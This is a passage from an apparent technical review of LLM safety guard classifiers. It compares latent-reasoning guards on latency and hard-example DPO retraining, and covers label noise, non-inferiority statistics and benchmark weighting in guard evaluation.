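| Full output | 50 | 664 ms | 61 ms | 11 |

The verdict takes 70 milliseconds, even with 32 extra tokens. Writing the final fields takes another 435 milliseconds, or 86% of the total. An operator who needs only a label can stop the output after the winner.

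ARBITER's times seem too long for the amount of text it writes. Reconstructing all three parts of a trace adds about 2.3 seconds to LR-Guard's total time, while ARBITER takes more than 9 seconds to write similar text with the same base model and processor. LR-Guard may reconstruct the three parts in parallel, which would explain some of the gap, but a better implementation of ARBITER would probably still reduce the ratio of 133 considerably. It would not change the 70-millisecond figure.

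### Choosing among the designs

The table compares the four guards on what a developer would need to build and run them.

| | CoLaGuard-8B | RealGuard-8B | LPG-4B | LR-Guard-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training stages | Eight: written reasoning, six replacements, final compression | Three, starting from a finished GuardReasoner | One | One, after training ARBITER |
| Latent steps in sequence | 6 | Up to 6, average 1.6 | 10 | None; 32 tokens in one pass |
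| Need for a reasoning teacher | Written rationales only | Written rationales and a model already trained on them | Written rationales and summaries; the model supplies its own hidden states | A trained teacher's texts, hidden states and label probabilities |
| Reported time per input | 342 ms | 57 ms | 748 ms | 505 ms, or 70 ms for the verdict |
| Conditions | H100, batch size not given | Batches of 8, processor not given | A100, one at a time | H100, one at a time |

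The times in this table cannot be used to rank the guards. CoLaGuard-8B took 342 milliseconds in its developers' test and 59 in Liu and colleagues' test with batches of eight. ARBITER's time per input fell by a factor of 15 when the batch grew from 1 to 50. Even within Liu and colleagues' study, the 8B control without latent steps took 68 milliseconds and RealGuard took 57, although the control writes about the same number of tokens and runs fewer steps. Differences of ten milliseconds may reflect the software more than the guards' design.

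RealGuard's three stages are the most direct way to turn an existing explicit-reasoning guard into a latent one. Liu and colleagues report that the 8B model took 30 hours to train on four processors, not counting the search for good settings. Of the four methods, only LPG is designed for policies that change with each input. LR-Guard suits an operator who needs quick answers for one message at a time, if the developer is willing to train a teacher model first.

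A developer whose label-only guard falls short can first try gradually removing the rationale during training, as Deng and colleagues did in mathematics. This would use the rationales in training without adding latent steps. A latent guard is worth its extra computation only if it beats both the label-only guard and the one trained by gradual removal, with all three timed on the operator's hardware and at the batch size used in deployment.

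## Retraining on the cases the classifier gets wrong

DT-Guard has no latent steps. After the mixed-format training described earlier, Liu and colleagues found the training examples the model still got wrong and trained it further on those. About two thirds of its total gain over a label-only baseline came during this further training.

### Sorting examples by repeated sampling

A language model that samples its output can classify the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Liu and colleagues ran the model three times on each training example and counted the correct safety labels.

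| Correct labels | Group | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | Mastered | None |
| 1 or 2 of 3 | Unstable | DPO on the model's own correct and incorrect outputs |
| 0 of 3 | Failed | SFT with rationales, with these examples oversampled |

Three runs give only a rough sorting. If the model gets an example right with probability p on each run, the example lands in the three groups with these probabilities:

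| p | Mastered | Unstable | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 51.2% | 48.0% | 0.8% |
| 0.50 | 12.5% | 75.0% | 12.5% |
| 0.20 | 0.8% | 48.0% | 51.2% |

An example that the model nearly always gets right still has a one-in-seven chance of counting as unstable. Easy examples usually far outnumber hard ones, so the unstable group probably contains many easy examples.

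Running the classifier more times on each example separates hard examples from easy ones more reliably. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a 1.7-billion-parameter guard that the security company Sangfor runs in production. They sample it eight times per example and call the example hard if any verdict is wrong or the average confidence is 0.8 or less. But this guard gives its verdict in its first token, so a single run gives the probability that the eight samples estimate. Repeated sampling is worth the extra compute mainly when the model writes a rationale first, because the label then depends on which rationale it writes.

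### One preference pair in numbers

For an unstable example, Liu and colleagues pair an output that has the correct label with one that doesn't. The DPO loss for a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻ is

L = −log σ(β [log (p_θ(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log (p_θ(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x))]).

Here p_θ is the model in training and p_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives the loss from reinforcement learning with a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from p_ref. The best model under that penalty has p(y | x) proportional to p_ref(y | x) exp(r / β), where r is the reward. Solving for r gives β log(p / p_ref) plus a term that is the same for every output. That term cancels when the loss compares two outputs, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

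Suppose the model labels the shopkeeper's question "Safe" twice and "Unsafe" once. The preferred output has a rationale about thefts from the user's own shop and ends in "Safe", while the rejected output has a rationale about learning thieves' methods and ends in "Unsafe". The log-probabilities below are invented.

| Output | Before DPO | After some training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −40 | −38 | +2 |
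| Rejected | −38 | −43 | −5 |

At the start, both changes are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. After some training, the changes differ by 7, so with β = 0.1 the loss is −log σ(0.7) = 0.403. The pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.50 to 0.33, so pairs the model still ranks badly make up a larger share of the gradient.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the preferred output had fallen to −41 and the rejected one to −46, the loss would also be 0.403, even though the model would be less likely to write the preferred output than before.

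When all three outputs are wrong, none of them can serve as the preferred output. A developer could use the teacher's rationale instead, but the two texts would differ in style as well as verdict, and the model could lower the loss by imitating the teacher's phrasing. Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred texts if the preference data came from another model. DT-Guard's SFT on failed examples is similar, since it teaches the model to produce correct rationales and labels that it never produced by itself.

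### What each stage added to DT-Guard

All the scores below are F1 with label-only inference.

| Model | Prompts | Responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| After hard-case SFT | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.864 |
| After DPO | 0.886 | 0.870 | 0.878 |

DPO brought the largest gain of any stage, 1.4 points, even though its training outputs still contain rationales that DT-Guard never writes in use. Individual benchmarks moved much more than the averages:

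| Benchmark | First stage | Hard-case SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.723 | 0.660 | 0.697 |
| XSTest | 0.936 | 0.867 | 0.929 |
| S-Eval | 0.842 | 0.901 | 0.943 |
| Sorry-Bench | 0.702 | 0.818 | 0.846 |

Hard-case SFT lowered F1 on the mostly harmless prompts of ToxicChat and XSTest and raised it on Sorry-Bench's harmful requests. A model that simply flagged more prompts would show this pattern. The four scores were also close to those of the version trained on intent labels without rationales (0.665, 0.874, 0.909 and 0.798). The SFT stage may therefore have mostly reversed a shift in the model's cutoff that the first stage's rationales had caused.

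DPO then raised all four scores. Changing the cutoff would normally raise some of these scores and lower others, so this looks more like a real improvement in telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, although it comes from a single training run.

### The missing control

Liu and colleagues applied the hard-case stages only to a model trained with rationales, which leaves one cell of this table empty:

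| First-stage training | First stage only | With hard-case SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Intent labels, no rationales | 0.856 | Not tested |
| Intent labels and selected rationales | 0.860 | 0.878 |

If hard-case training without rationales (the empty cell) scored 0.874, hard-case training would add 1.8 points either way, and rationales would add the same 0.4 points as they do without it. If the score were 0.856, hard-case training would help only when combined with rationales. Without that score, the gain from 0.860 to 0.878 can't count as evidence for rationales.

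The control would be cheap to run. The label-only model would get extra SFT on the correct labels of its failed examples, and DPO on pairs of label-only outputs for the unstable ones. In the simplest case, where the whole output is "safe" or "unsafe", let z be the log-odds of the correct label. The two losses are then

L_SFT = −log σ(z_θ) and L_DPO = −log σ(β (z_θ − z_ref)).

SFT and DPO both use ordinary classification losses that increase z, but they weight examples differently. SFT gives the most weight to examples the model gets most wrong, while DPO starts every pair with the same weight.

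Results from Islam and Surdeanu's LEG may indicate what the control would show. Giving difficult prompts extra weight, without any written rationales, improved the larger version of LEG about as much as the DPO stage improved DT-Guard, but it did not improve the smaller version.

### GuardReasoner and NVIDIA

GuardReasoner used DPO on hard examples before DT-Guard did. Liu and colleagues sampled several outputs per example from the fine-tuned GuardReasoner and kept the examples with both correct and incorrect outputs. They then trained three more models on different subsets of the data and added the hard examples they found with those models. This gave 23,000 pairs of correct and incorrect outputs for the 1B model, 14,000 for the 3B and 15,000 for the 8B. Pairs from examples with more incorrect outputs got more weight, between 0.8 and 1.2.

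| Average F1 | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on rationales | 81.01 | 81.94 | 83.34 |
| DPO on the model's own hard examples | 81.53 | 82.15 | 83.59 |
| DPO with the other models' hard examples added | 81.98 | 82.61 | 84.04 |

The gains from DPO are consistent across model sizes but below one point. GuardReasoner writes rationales when in use, so DPO directly trains the kind of output it produces then. At 1B, F1 on prompts fell from 78.57 to 77.18, but a three-point rise on refusals more than made up for it. Na reached 81.93 by fine-tuning without DPO, compared with 82.05 for the released GuardReasoner-1B, so better fine-tuning may provide most of the benefit.

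Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA sampled a reasoning guard four times on each WildGuardMix training example. The guard was right all four times on 85% of the examples. They treated the examples it got right two or three times as near the decision boundary, added extra copies of these to the original training set, and fine-tuned again. They report a gain of about half a point on safety benchmarks, to an average F1 of 0.848. Their mixed-format model had already reached 0.847 in label-only mode without this second round of fine-tuning.

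Sreedhar and colleagues also tried GRPO on the difficult examples, using the same reinforcement learning method that Ferrao and colleagues used with intents, and average F1 fell by 1.1 points. They didn't test DPO, so their results neither support nor contradict DT-Guard's largest gain.

Ming and colleagues had more success with GRPO, which they ran on all the data collected so far, with larger penalties where the guard was wrong most often. F1 rose from 93.5 to 98.4 on harmful requests disguised as role-play, but fell from 73.2 to 68.7 on requests disguised in mathematical symbols, an attack the guard had not yet trained on.

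### Mislabeled examples that look hard

DT-Guard gives extra training to the examples it gets wrong every time. Sreedhar and colleagues instead leave out examples with fewer than two correct answers in four, to separate difficult cases from annotation errors. Their argument is better, because if the shopkeeper's question is mislabeled "Unsafe", a good classifier will answer "Safe" all three times and DT-Guard will give it extra training on the wrong label.

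Earlier work on other tasks supports this concern. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) tracked the probability a model gave each example's label during training. They used persistently low probability to flag likely errors in two language datasets, then relabeled a sample by hand. Of the flagged examples, 67% in one dataset and 76% in the other were mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 13% and 4% of the rest. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports that a model's predictions for mislabeled images mostly disagree with the labels throughout training, while its predictions for hard but correctly labeled images alternate between agreeing and disagreeing.

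Even a small number of mislabeled examples can therefore make up much of the failed group. Suppose 200 of 10,000 examples are mislabeled and the model gives the true answer every time on 160 of them. If it also fails persistently on 2% of the other 9,800, the failed group has 356 examples, and 45% of them are mislabeled. Oversampling this group concentrates the label errors, whereas in Na's label-noise test they were spread through the data.

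Labeling errors appear to be common in GuardReasoner's test data. When Liu and colleagues had three people relabel a sample of the 8B model's apparent mistakes, its average F1 rose from 84.09 to 90.98. This increase overstates how common the errors are, because the annotators had read the model's explanations and reviewed only cases where a correction would raise its score. A developer should still have people check the cases the model got wrong before training on them, ideally without seeing the model's answers.

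### Losing the easy cases

Training only on hard examples can worsen performance on other examples. Ming and colleagues measured this on two new threats, using about 4,000 synthetic examples for each. Every version started from the same base model and also trained on the data kept from earlier rounds.

| New examples used | Gambling: number | Gambling: F1 | Role-play: number | Role-play: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
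| All | 4,000 | 97.3 | 4,000 | 98.5 |
| Hard ones only | 2,080 | 90.1 | 1,674 | 89.4 |
| Hard ones and some easy ones | 2,740 | 98.6 | 2,235 | 98.4 |

Adding back about 600 easy examples recovered eight or nine points. The deployed guard had missed most harmful gambling requests, so the hard examples were mainly harmful, and a model trained on them alone flagged too much. Adding the easy examples cut its false-positive rate from 8.8% to 1.5%. Most of them were harmless requests, which the guard already handled well. When Ming and colleagues added more harmful ones instead, the false-positive rate was still 8.0%.

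Swayamdipta and colleagues saw a more extreme version of this on a common-sense dataset. Training on the most ambiguous third of the examples beat training on a random third, but with only the most ambiguous 17%, the model did no better than chance until they replaced a tenth of that subset with easy examples.

DT-Guard's drop on ToxicChat and XSTest after hard-case SFT may be a milder case of the same problem. Sreedhar and colleagues guard against it by keeping the original training set in the second round. GuardReasoner adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with a weight of 2, to the DPO loss, which also helps keep the probability of the preferred outputs from falling.

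### Rationales that never appear in use

DT-Guard's pairs contain rationales, so the sorting measures how well the model does when it reasons in writing. An example that the model gets right with a rationale but wrong without one counts as mastered and receives no further training, although a label-only classifier needs to work on such examples.

The DPO loss has a related weakness because it sums log-probabilities over the whole output. The difference of 7 in the worked pair could come entirely from 280 rationale tokens that each shift by 0.025. Once the rationale supports one label, that label is nearly certain to follow, so the model has little to learn from it. For the SFT stage, a component-weighted loss like the one Islam and colleagues used would give the label more weight.

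DT-Guard's label-only scores improved, so some of what it learned from the rationales or the harder examples carried over. A developer can make this transfer more reliable by sorting examples based on the model's label-only outputs and building at least some of the DPO pairs from labels alone. Scoring the model with and without written reasoning after each training stage would then show whether an improvement extends to the label-only mode that operators use.

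## Showing that accuracy is preserved

Liu and colleagues conclude from DT-Guard's scores that a guard can learn reasoning during training and then classify without writing it out. This conclusion combines the claim that the label-only classifier is as accurate as a guard that writes out its reasons with the claim that training on rationales made it more accurate than training on labels alone would have. Either claim can be true without the other. If a classifier trained only on labels already matches one that writes out its reasoning, as Na found on a small Llama model, a classifier trained on rationales will probably match it too, and people will wrongly attribute that accuracy to the rationales.

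### Four versions of one model

Testing both claims requires four versions of one base model, all trained on the same examples. The table uses label-first targets for the versions that output only labels, but another design would work as well.

| Version | Training target for the shopkeeper's question | Output in use |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| Rationales in training only | "Safe", then a rationale about thefts from the user's own shop | "Safe", then stop |
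| Rationales in training and use | The same rationale, then "Safe" | A new rationale, then "Safe" |
| Swapped rationales | "Safe", then a rationale from another harmless prompt | "Safe", then stop |

To show that accuracy is preserved, a developer compares the classifier trained on rationales but outputting only labels with one that also writes rationales in use. Comparing the first classifier with one trained only on labels shows whether the rationales helped.

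The swapped version is needed because rationales can help for reasons unrelated to their content. They give the model more text to predict, which may keep it from memorizing labels. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) tests this idea on a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. A model trained with rationales moved to the wrong examples relied more on misleading patterns than one trained with the right rationales. The paper also compares several kinds of rationale for common-sense questions. Two kinds gave different results even though they averaged 60 and 62 tokens, so length alone can't explain the effect.

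Wadhwa and colleagues scrambled the words inside each rationale. Moving whole rationales between examples is a stricter control, because a scrambled rationale still contains the words that link the question to its answer. In safety data, rationales should be swapped only between examples with the same label. If the shopkeeper's question received a rationale from a bomb request, the rationale would contradict the label, and the control would measure the harm done by contradictions.

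The versions also need comparable training compute. Suppose the average prompt has 200 tokens, a label 3 and a rationale 280. One pass over the data then covers 203 tokens per example without rationales and 483 with them, so the labels-only version could make 2.4 passes with the compute used for one pass with rationales. The extra passes matter because a longer schedule improved Na's encoder by about half a point. CoLaGuard's training makes ten passes, so a fair comparison would give the labels-only version ten as well, or as many as keep improving its validation score.

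Finally, each version needs several training runs. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns against treating many observations from one run as many experiments. Testing on seven thousand prompts shows how good one trained model is, but very little about how much a second run of the same recipe would differ. Krishnamachari suggests at least ten seeds. If both versions use the same seeds and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds, the one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.84 points below the average difference with three seeds and 0.29 points below it with ten.

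### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a developer tests an old and a new guard on 100 prompts. On 8 prompts only the new guard is wrong, and on 3 only the old guard is wrong. The new guard is 5 points less accurate, but an exact McNemar test, which uses only the prompts that exactly one guard gets wrong, gives a p-value of 0.23. The test set is too small for the difference to be significant, and the data are compatible with a loss of more than 10 points.

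A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new guard. The developer first fixes a margin Δ, the largest loss that would still count as preserved accuracy. The null hypothesis is that the new guard is worse by at least this much:

H₀: accuracy(new) − accuracy(old) ≤ −Δ.

The developer rejects the hypothesis that accuracy fell by at least Δ if the lower confidence bound on the difference in accuracy is above −Δ. A small or noisy test gives a low bound, so the developer can no longer mistake an inconclusive result for evidence that accuracy was preserved.

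A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, used McNemar tests and found significant differences between the two languages for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, which was within the paper's margin of 10. That margin suits puzzles of roughly matched difficulty but would be far too wide for a safety classifier.

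### A worked example

WildGuard's test set has 1,756 prompts in the version that Sai and colleagues used. Suppose an explicit-reasoning guard and a label-only guard both classify them. On 60 prompts only the new, label-only guard is wrong, and on 50 only the old one is. With b = 60, c = 50 and n = 1,756, the difference in accuracy is

d = (c − b) / n = −10 / 1,756 = −0.57 points,

and its standard error is

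SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = 10.49 / 1,756 = 0.60 points.

The one-sided 95% lower bound is −0.57 − 1.645 × 0.60 = −1.55 points, so the label-only guard meets a margin of 2 points but not a margin of 1. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.39, which does not show whether the guard meets either margin.

A paired comparison helps because the prompts that both guards get right or both get wrong don't affect b or c. If the guards made 170 and 160 errors in total and the developer treated these as results from two separate sets of prompts, the standard error would be 0.98 points and the bound about −2.2, so the guard would miss the 2-point margin too.

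With a test set of this size, two guards that are equally accurate in the long run but disagree this often would meet a 1-point margin only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,900 prompts.

Some researchers require the whole two-sided 95% interval to lie above −Δ, which is Krishnamachari's method. The lower bound here would be −1.74. Others use a two-sided 90% interval, whose lower end is the same as the one-sided 95% bound. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses the 90% interval to test whether compressed coding models solve nearly as many tasks as less compressed ones, with a margin of 3 points. The 3-billion-parameter model passed easily. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models narrowly failed, with a corrected p-value of 0.051 against the usual cutoff of 0.05.

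### Choosing the margin

A developer who chooses the margin after seeing the results can always make it wide enough to pass. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) registered a 2-point accuracy margin in advance, partly because its paired comparisons could not resolve anything smaller. It recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action would be much worse than a human review. That seems right for a guard, because at a million messages a day, a 2-point loss in accuracy means 20,000 more errors daily.

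The margin can also be compared with the variation between training runs. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), the researchers fixed a margin of 0.02 and then found that the best and worst of three seeds differed by about as much, 0.018 for one classifier and 0.021 for another. They also report the smallest margin each comparison would have met, so that readers can apply their own. In the worked example, the smallest margin would be 1.55 points. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports only the smallest margin, with no pass or fail. Its test has more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make a trivially small effect statistically significant.

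A claim that the classifier preserves the benefit of rationales also requires a margin smaller than that benefit, meaning the gain from written reasoning over labels alone. If reasoning adds 1 point and the margin is 2, a classifier trained without rationales can count as preserving their benefit. In Na's comparison, the labels-only Llama was 0.07 points ahead, so there was no benefit to preserve.

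When reasoning does help, the developer can express the margin as a share of the gain. Written reasoning added 3.3 points in Sreedhar and colleagues' tests on custom policies, so a margin of 1 point would require a label-only classifier to keep about 70% of that gain. Their mixed-format version, used without reasoning, kept 30% of it.

### Resampling for F1

The standard error formula works for accuracy because accuracy is an average over prompts. F1 isn't, and the same change in accuracy can correspond to quite different changes in F1. Suppose 750 of the 1,756 prompts are harmful, and the old guard misses 100 of them and raises 60 false alarms, for an F1 of 89.0.

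| Errors only the old guard makes | Errors only the new guard makes | New guard's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 missed harmful prompts | 60 false alarms | 89.2 |
| 50 false alarms | 60 missed harmful prompts | 87.4 |

Accuracy falls by 0.57 points in both rows, while F1 rises by 0.1 in one and falls by 1.6 in the other.

The paired bootstrap gives a confidence bound for F1 without a formula:

1. Draw 1,756 prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
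2. For each prompt drawn, take the outputs of both guards.
3. Compute both F1 scores on this sample and subtract the old guard's from the new one's.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and sort the differences. The 500th from the bottom is the one-sided 95% lower bound.

Drawing the prompts separately for each guard would discard the pairing and widen the interval. If the headline score is an average over benchmarks, each repetition should resample prompts within each benchmark and then average the benchmark scores as the headline score does.

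A developer should resample independent units. SafeRLHF, a response benchmark, comes from a dataset with two responses to each question, so the developer should resample questions and keep each question's responses together. Jailbreak versions of the same request should also stay together. Treating related examples as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow.

The bootstrap holds the trained models fixed, so it measures random variation from the choice of test examples but not from training. A developer still has to repeat the training to see how much results vary between runs.

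### What five papers compared

The table lists the tested versions of five of the guards described earlier. A guard with latent steps counts as using rationales only in training, because it outputs none at inference.

| Guard | Labels only | Rationales in training only | Rationales in training and use | Swapped or shuffled rationales | Training runs per version | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
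| DT-Guard | Yes | Yes | No | No | No repeats reported | None |
| CoLaGuard | No | Yes, with latent steps | Yes | No | No repeats reported | None |
| LPG | Unclear | Yes, with latent steps | Yes | No | No repeats reported | Intervals for decoding only |
| LR-Guard | No | Yes, with 32 extra tokens | Yes, its teacher | No | Three | Standard deviations |
| LeanGuard | Yes | No | Yes | No | Three | Standard deviations |

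None has the full set, even counting the appendices, and they lack different parts of it. DT-Guard's experiments can show whether training on rationales worked better than training on labels alone. But no version of DT-Guard writes out its reasoning when classifying, so its claim to match reasoning guards relies on comparisons with other groups' models. Running the rationale-trained versions once more with reasoning switched on would supply the missing scores without further training.

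CoLaGuard and LR-Guard have the opposite gap. Their developers compared them with explicit-reasoning guards but did not train a labels-only version on the same data. As discussed earlier, it is unclear whether LPG's version without latent steps learned from rationales.

LeanGuard's same-base comparison on Llama is the best evidence on whether labels alone can match written reasoning. Na set no margin for an acceptable loss, but the published figures allow a rough test. With three runs per version and a standard deviation of at most 0.4, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the difference (labels alone minus written reasoning) is about −0.6 points. Labels alone would therefore meet a 1-point margin on these benchmarks, but not a half-point margin. The bound does not include uncertainty from the choice of test prompts.

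*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* gives standard deviations for all nine combinations of training and test data, so a similar calculation is possible for LR-Guard. If the scores of its teacher, ARBITER, are taken as exact, the lower bound stays above −1 point in seven combinations. In the other two, where the model was trained on AEGIS 2.0, it is about −2.4 on WildGuardMix and −2.3 on ToxicChat. The overall average doesn't show this loss, because it is slightly above the teacher's.

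The 15 runs per model in LPG's appendix all come from one trained version of each guard. For LPG on the altered DynaBench, Li and colleagues report a 95% interval of ±0.14 points and conclude that the ranking of the guards is stable. This interval measures only how much accuracy varies when the same model is run again on the same 100 examples. Accuracy would vary much more with a different 100 examples, because at 72% accuracy the sampling error is about ±9 points for 100 examples and about ±4 for the full test set. Retraining the guards would add further variation.

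The 15-run test also left out DynaGuard-8B, LPG's closest competitor on that benchmark. Li and colleagues cite leads of 7 to 13 points over the models in the test, but LPG leads DynaGuard-8B by 0.37 points.

### One average, ten benchmarks

Rationales seemed to make little difference to DT-Guard's average F1 on prompts. The table compares the version trained on intent labels but no rationales to the selective version, which had rationales for all Borderline examples and half of the others.

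| Prompt benchmark | No rationales | Selective rationales | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.874 | 0.936 | +6.2 |
| ToxicChat | 0.665 | 0.723 | +5.8 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 0.768 | 0.803 | +3.5 |
| WildGuard | 0.870 | 0.888 | +1.8 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.844 | 0.851 | +0.7 |
| HarmBench | 0.995 | 0.998 | +0.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.0 |
| Aegis | 0.910 | 0.850 | −6.0 |
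| S-Eval | 0.909 | 0.842 | −6.7 |
| Sorry-Bench | 0.798 | 0.702 | −9.6 |
| Average | 0.863 | 0.859 | −0.4 |

The average fell by 0.4 points, while the typical benchmark changed by 4. If these ten benchmarks are a sample of those the developers might have used, the average change is −0.4 plus or minus 3.8 points, so a different selection could have produced a clear gain or a clear loss.

If every Sorry-Bench request counts as harmful, the guard with an F1 of 0.798 catches 66% of them, and the one with 0.702 catches 54%. The selective version would be a poor choice for a service that receives many such requests, but a better one for a service whose users mostly ask harmless questions that sound dangerous.

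The response-side results are more favorable to rationales. F1 rose on six of seven benchmarks and fell by 0.2 points on the other. Gains on six benchmarks are more convincing than a large gain on one, though one training run per version is still too few to be sure.

F1 scores from different benchmarks also have different baselines. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) reports that ToxicChat has 362 harmful and 2,491 safe examples, while Aegis has 233 harmful and 126 safe prompts. A guard that flags everything would score 0.225 on ToxicChat, 0.787 on Aegis, and 1.000 on a benchmark of only harmful prompts. The selective DT-Guard's 0.850 on Aegis is about six points above that baseline, while its 0.723 on ToxicChat is about 50 points above.

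Whether a guard passes can depend on how the benchmarks are weighted. A macro average weights every benchmark equally, while a micro average, as guard papers use the term, weights each by its number of examples. CoLaGuard's five prompt benchmarks range from 239 examples in HarmBench to 2,853 in ToxicChat, which makes up 41% of the total, so one HarmBench prompt counts as much in the macro average as about twelve ToxicChat prompts.

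| Average F1 on prompts | GuardReasoner-8B | CoLaGuard-8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro | 84.40 | 84.23 | −0.17 |
| Micro | 80.83 | 79.77 | −1.06 |

With a margin of 1 point, CoLaGuard could pass on the macro average but would certainly fail on the micro average. Sai and colleagues report both but base their claim of a match on the macro average. Na's average over three tasks gives the two refusal benchmarks together as much weight as the six prompt benchmarks.

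Neither weighting is correct in general. Before testing, a developer should choose the one closer to the expected traffic and set a margin for each benchmark that matters by itself. If the guard has to pass on all of these benchmarks, the developer doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, but the guard is less likely to pass. For example, a guard with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent benchmarks has a 59% chance of passing all five.

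### Baselines in their best and worst form

For other companies' guards with several decision settings, Liu and colleagues report whichever setting scored best on each benchmark. No operator could reproduce such a score, because operators don't know which benchmark their live traffic resembles. Suppose a guard scores 0.60 and 0.90 on two benchmarks with a strict setting, and 0.70 and 0.80 with a loose one. Each setting averages 0.75, but taking the better score on each benchmark gives an average of 0.80.

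This practice favors the baselines, so DT-Guard's lead over them is probably larger than it appears. It does not affect the comparison between DT-Guard's own versions, but it makes the ranking of the baselines less reliable, since a guard with three settings has more chances to score well than a guard with one.

CoLaGuard's main comparison errs in the other direction. Sai and colleagues used GuardReasoner before its preference training as the baseline, which leaves out the 0.7 points that training added. An appendix table also lists GuardReasoner's combined score as 83.13, its average on responses alone, instead of the correct 83.77 given in the main text. The error makes a tie look like a 0.65-point lead for CoLaGuard.

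LPG's results on unfamiliar benchmarks have a more serious problem. For WildGuard, Li and colleagues count an example as unsafe if either the prompt or the response is harmful. But the scores they list for GPT-4o, GuardReasoner-8B and ShieldGemma-9B match, to two decimal places, Sai and colleagues' scores for prompts alone. LPG's 84.09 therefore measures something different from GuardReasoner's 89.17. Li and colleagues' HarmBench column lists Llama Guard 3 at 67.96, which is ShieldGemma-9B's score. Sai and colleagues report 98.94 for Llama Guard 3, which is higher than LPG's 96.44. The test sets may also differ, since one paper describes 320 harmful behaviors and the other 239 prompts. A developer can avoid all of these problems by running every guard on the same examples.

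### Wrong and mismatched labels

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) relabeled 32,460 examples from nine safety datasets, including ToxicChat, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails and S-Eval. Three language models from different companies labeled each example as safe or unsafe and chose among 15 categories of harm. The models agreed fully on 20,133 examples, or 62%, and people chose the labels for the other 12,327.

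The 38% figure shows how much of the material in these benchmarks is open to dispute, but it doesn't mean that 38% of the original labels were wrong. Two models that both call an example unsafe but choose different categories also count as disagreeing. And nobody reviewed the examples on which all three models agreed, though all three could have made the same mistake.

Some disputes come from how the label is defined. *CourtGuard* (2026) points out that WildGuard labels harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals separately, and that a single verdict loses this information. If a user asks for a bomb recipe and the chatbot declines, the prompt is harmful but the response is not, so either verdict on the whole exchange will seem wrong to someone. The Breeze Guard researchers count a ToxicChat prompt as harmful if it is toxic or a jailbreak attempt, and they count "needs caution" in Aegis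 as harmful. Other choices would change the scores even if the guard stayed the same.

Differences in how "unsafe" is defined can easily be larger than any effect of rationales. Before further training, Qwen3Guard-8B led Llama Guard 3's 8B model by 10.4 points of F1 on Mo and colleagues' benchmark. After both models were trained on the new labels, the lead shrank to 0.8 points. Most of the original gap evidently came from differences in what the two models had learned to classify as unsafe.

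In a paired comparison, labels need rechecking only where the two guards disagree. When both give the same answer, correcting the label changes their accuracy equally, so the difference stays the same. In the worked example, the guards disagree on 110 prompts, and ideally the people rechecking those labels can't see which guard gave which answer. These prompts are likely to be hard, and Ferrao and colleagues' new labels for hard WildGuardMix prompts differed from the originals 27.5% of the time.

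Suppose the reviewers find that the benchmark label is wrong on 20 of the new guard's 60 errors and on 5 of the old guard's 50. Each correction removes an error from one guard and adds one to the other, so the new guard now has 45 errors of its own and the old one has 65. The accuracy difference changes from −0.57 to +1.14 points, with a lower bound of +0.16. The new guard had missed the 1-point margin, but with the corrected labels it is more accurate than the old one.

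Random label errors make non-inferiority easier to show. If a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, the measured difference in accuracy is 1 − 2e times the true one. With 10% wrong, a true loss of 1.2 points is measured as 0.96, just inside a 1-point margin. Careless measurement therefore helps a developer who claims that accuracy is preserved, whereas it tends to count against one who claims an improvement. Benchmarks that are too easy also hide losses. All seven versions of DT-Guard score 1.000 on SimpleSafetyTests, so including it pulls every average difference between them toward zero.

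### Test data that resembles the training data

Overlap between training and test data can also hide accuracy losses. At worst, both contain the same examples, which every version of the classifier can memorize. LPG's training set includes 450 examples from XSTest, the size of the whole benchmark, so nobody can use XSTest to evaluate LPG. For DT-Guard, Liu and colleagues don't name their source datasets or describe removing benchmark examples.

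More often, the training and test examples differ but come from the same source. CoLaGuard was trained on parts of WildGuard, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. Weighted by size, 72% of its prompt tests and 61% of its response tests come from those four datasets. A guard can score well on such tests by learning the habits of one group of annotators, which it can do from labels alone. If rationales help mainly on unfamiliar inputs, as Sreedhar and colleagues' results suggest, these tests will understate both the benefit of rationales and the accuracy lost by dropping them.

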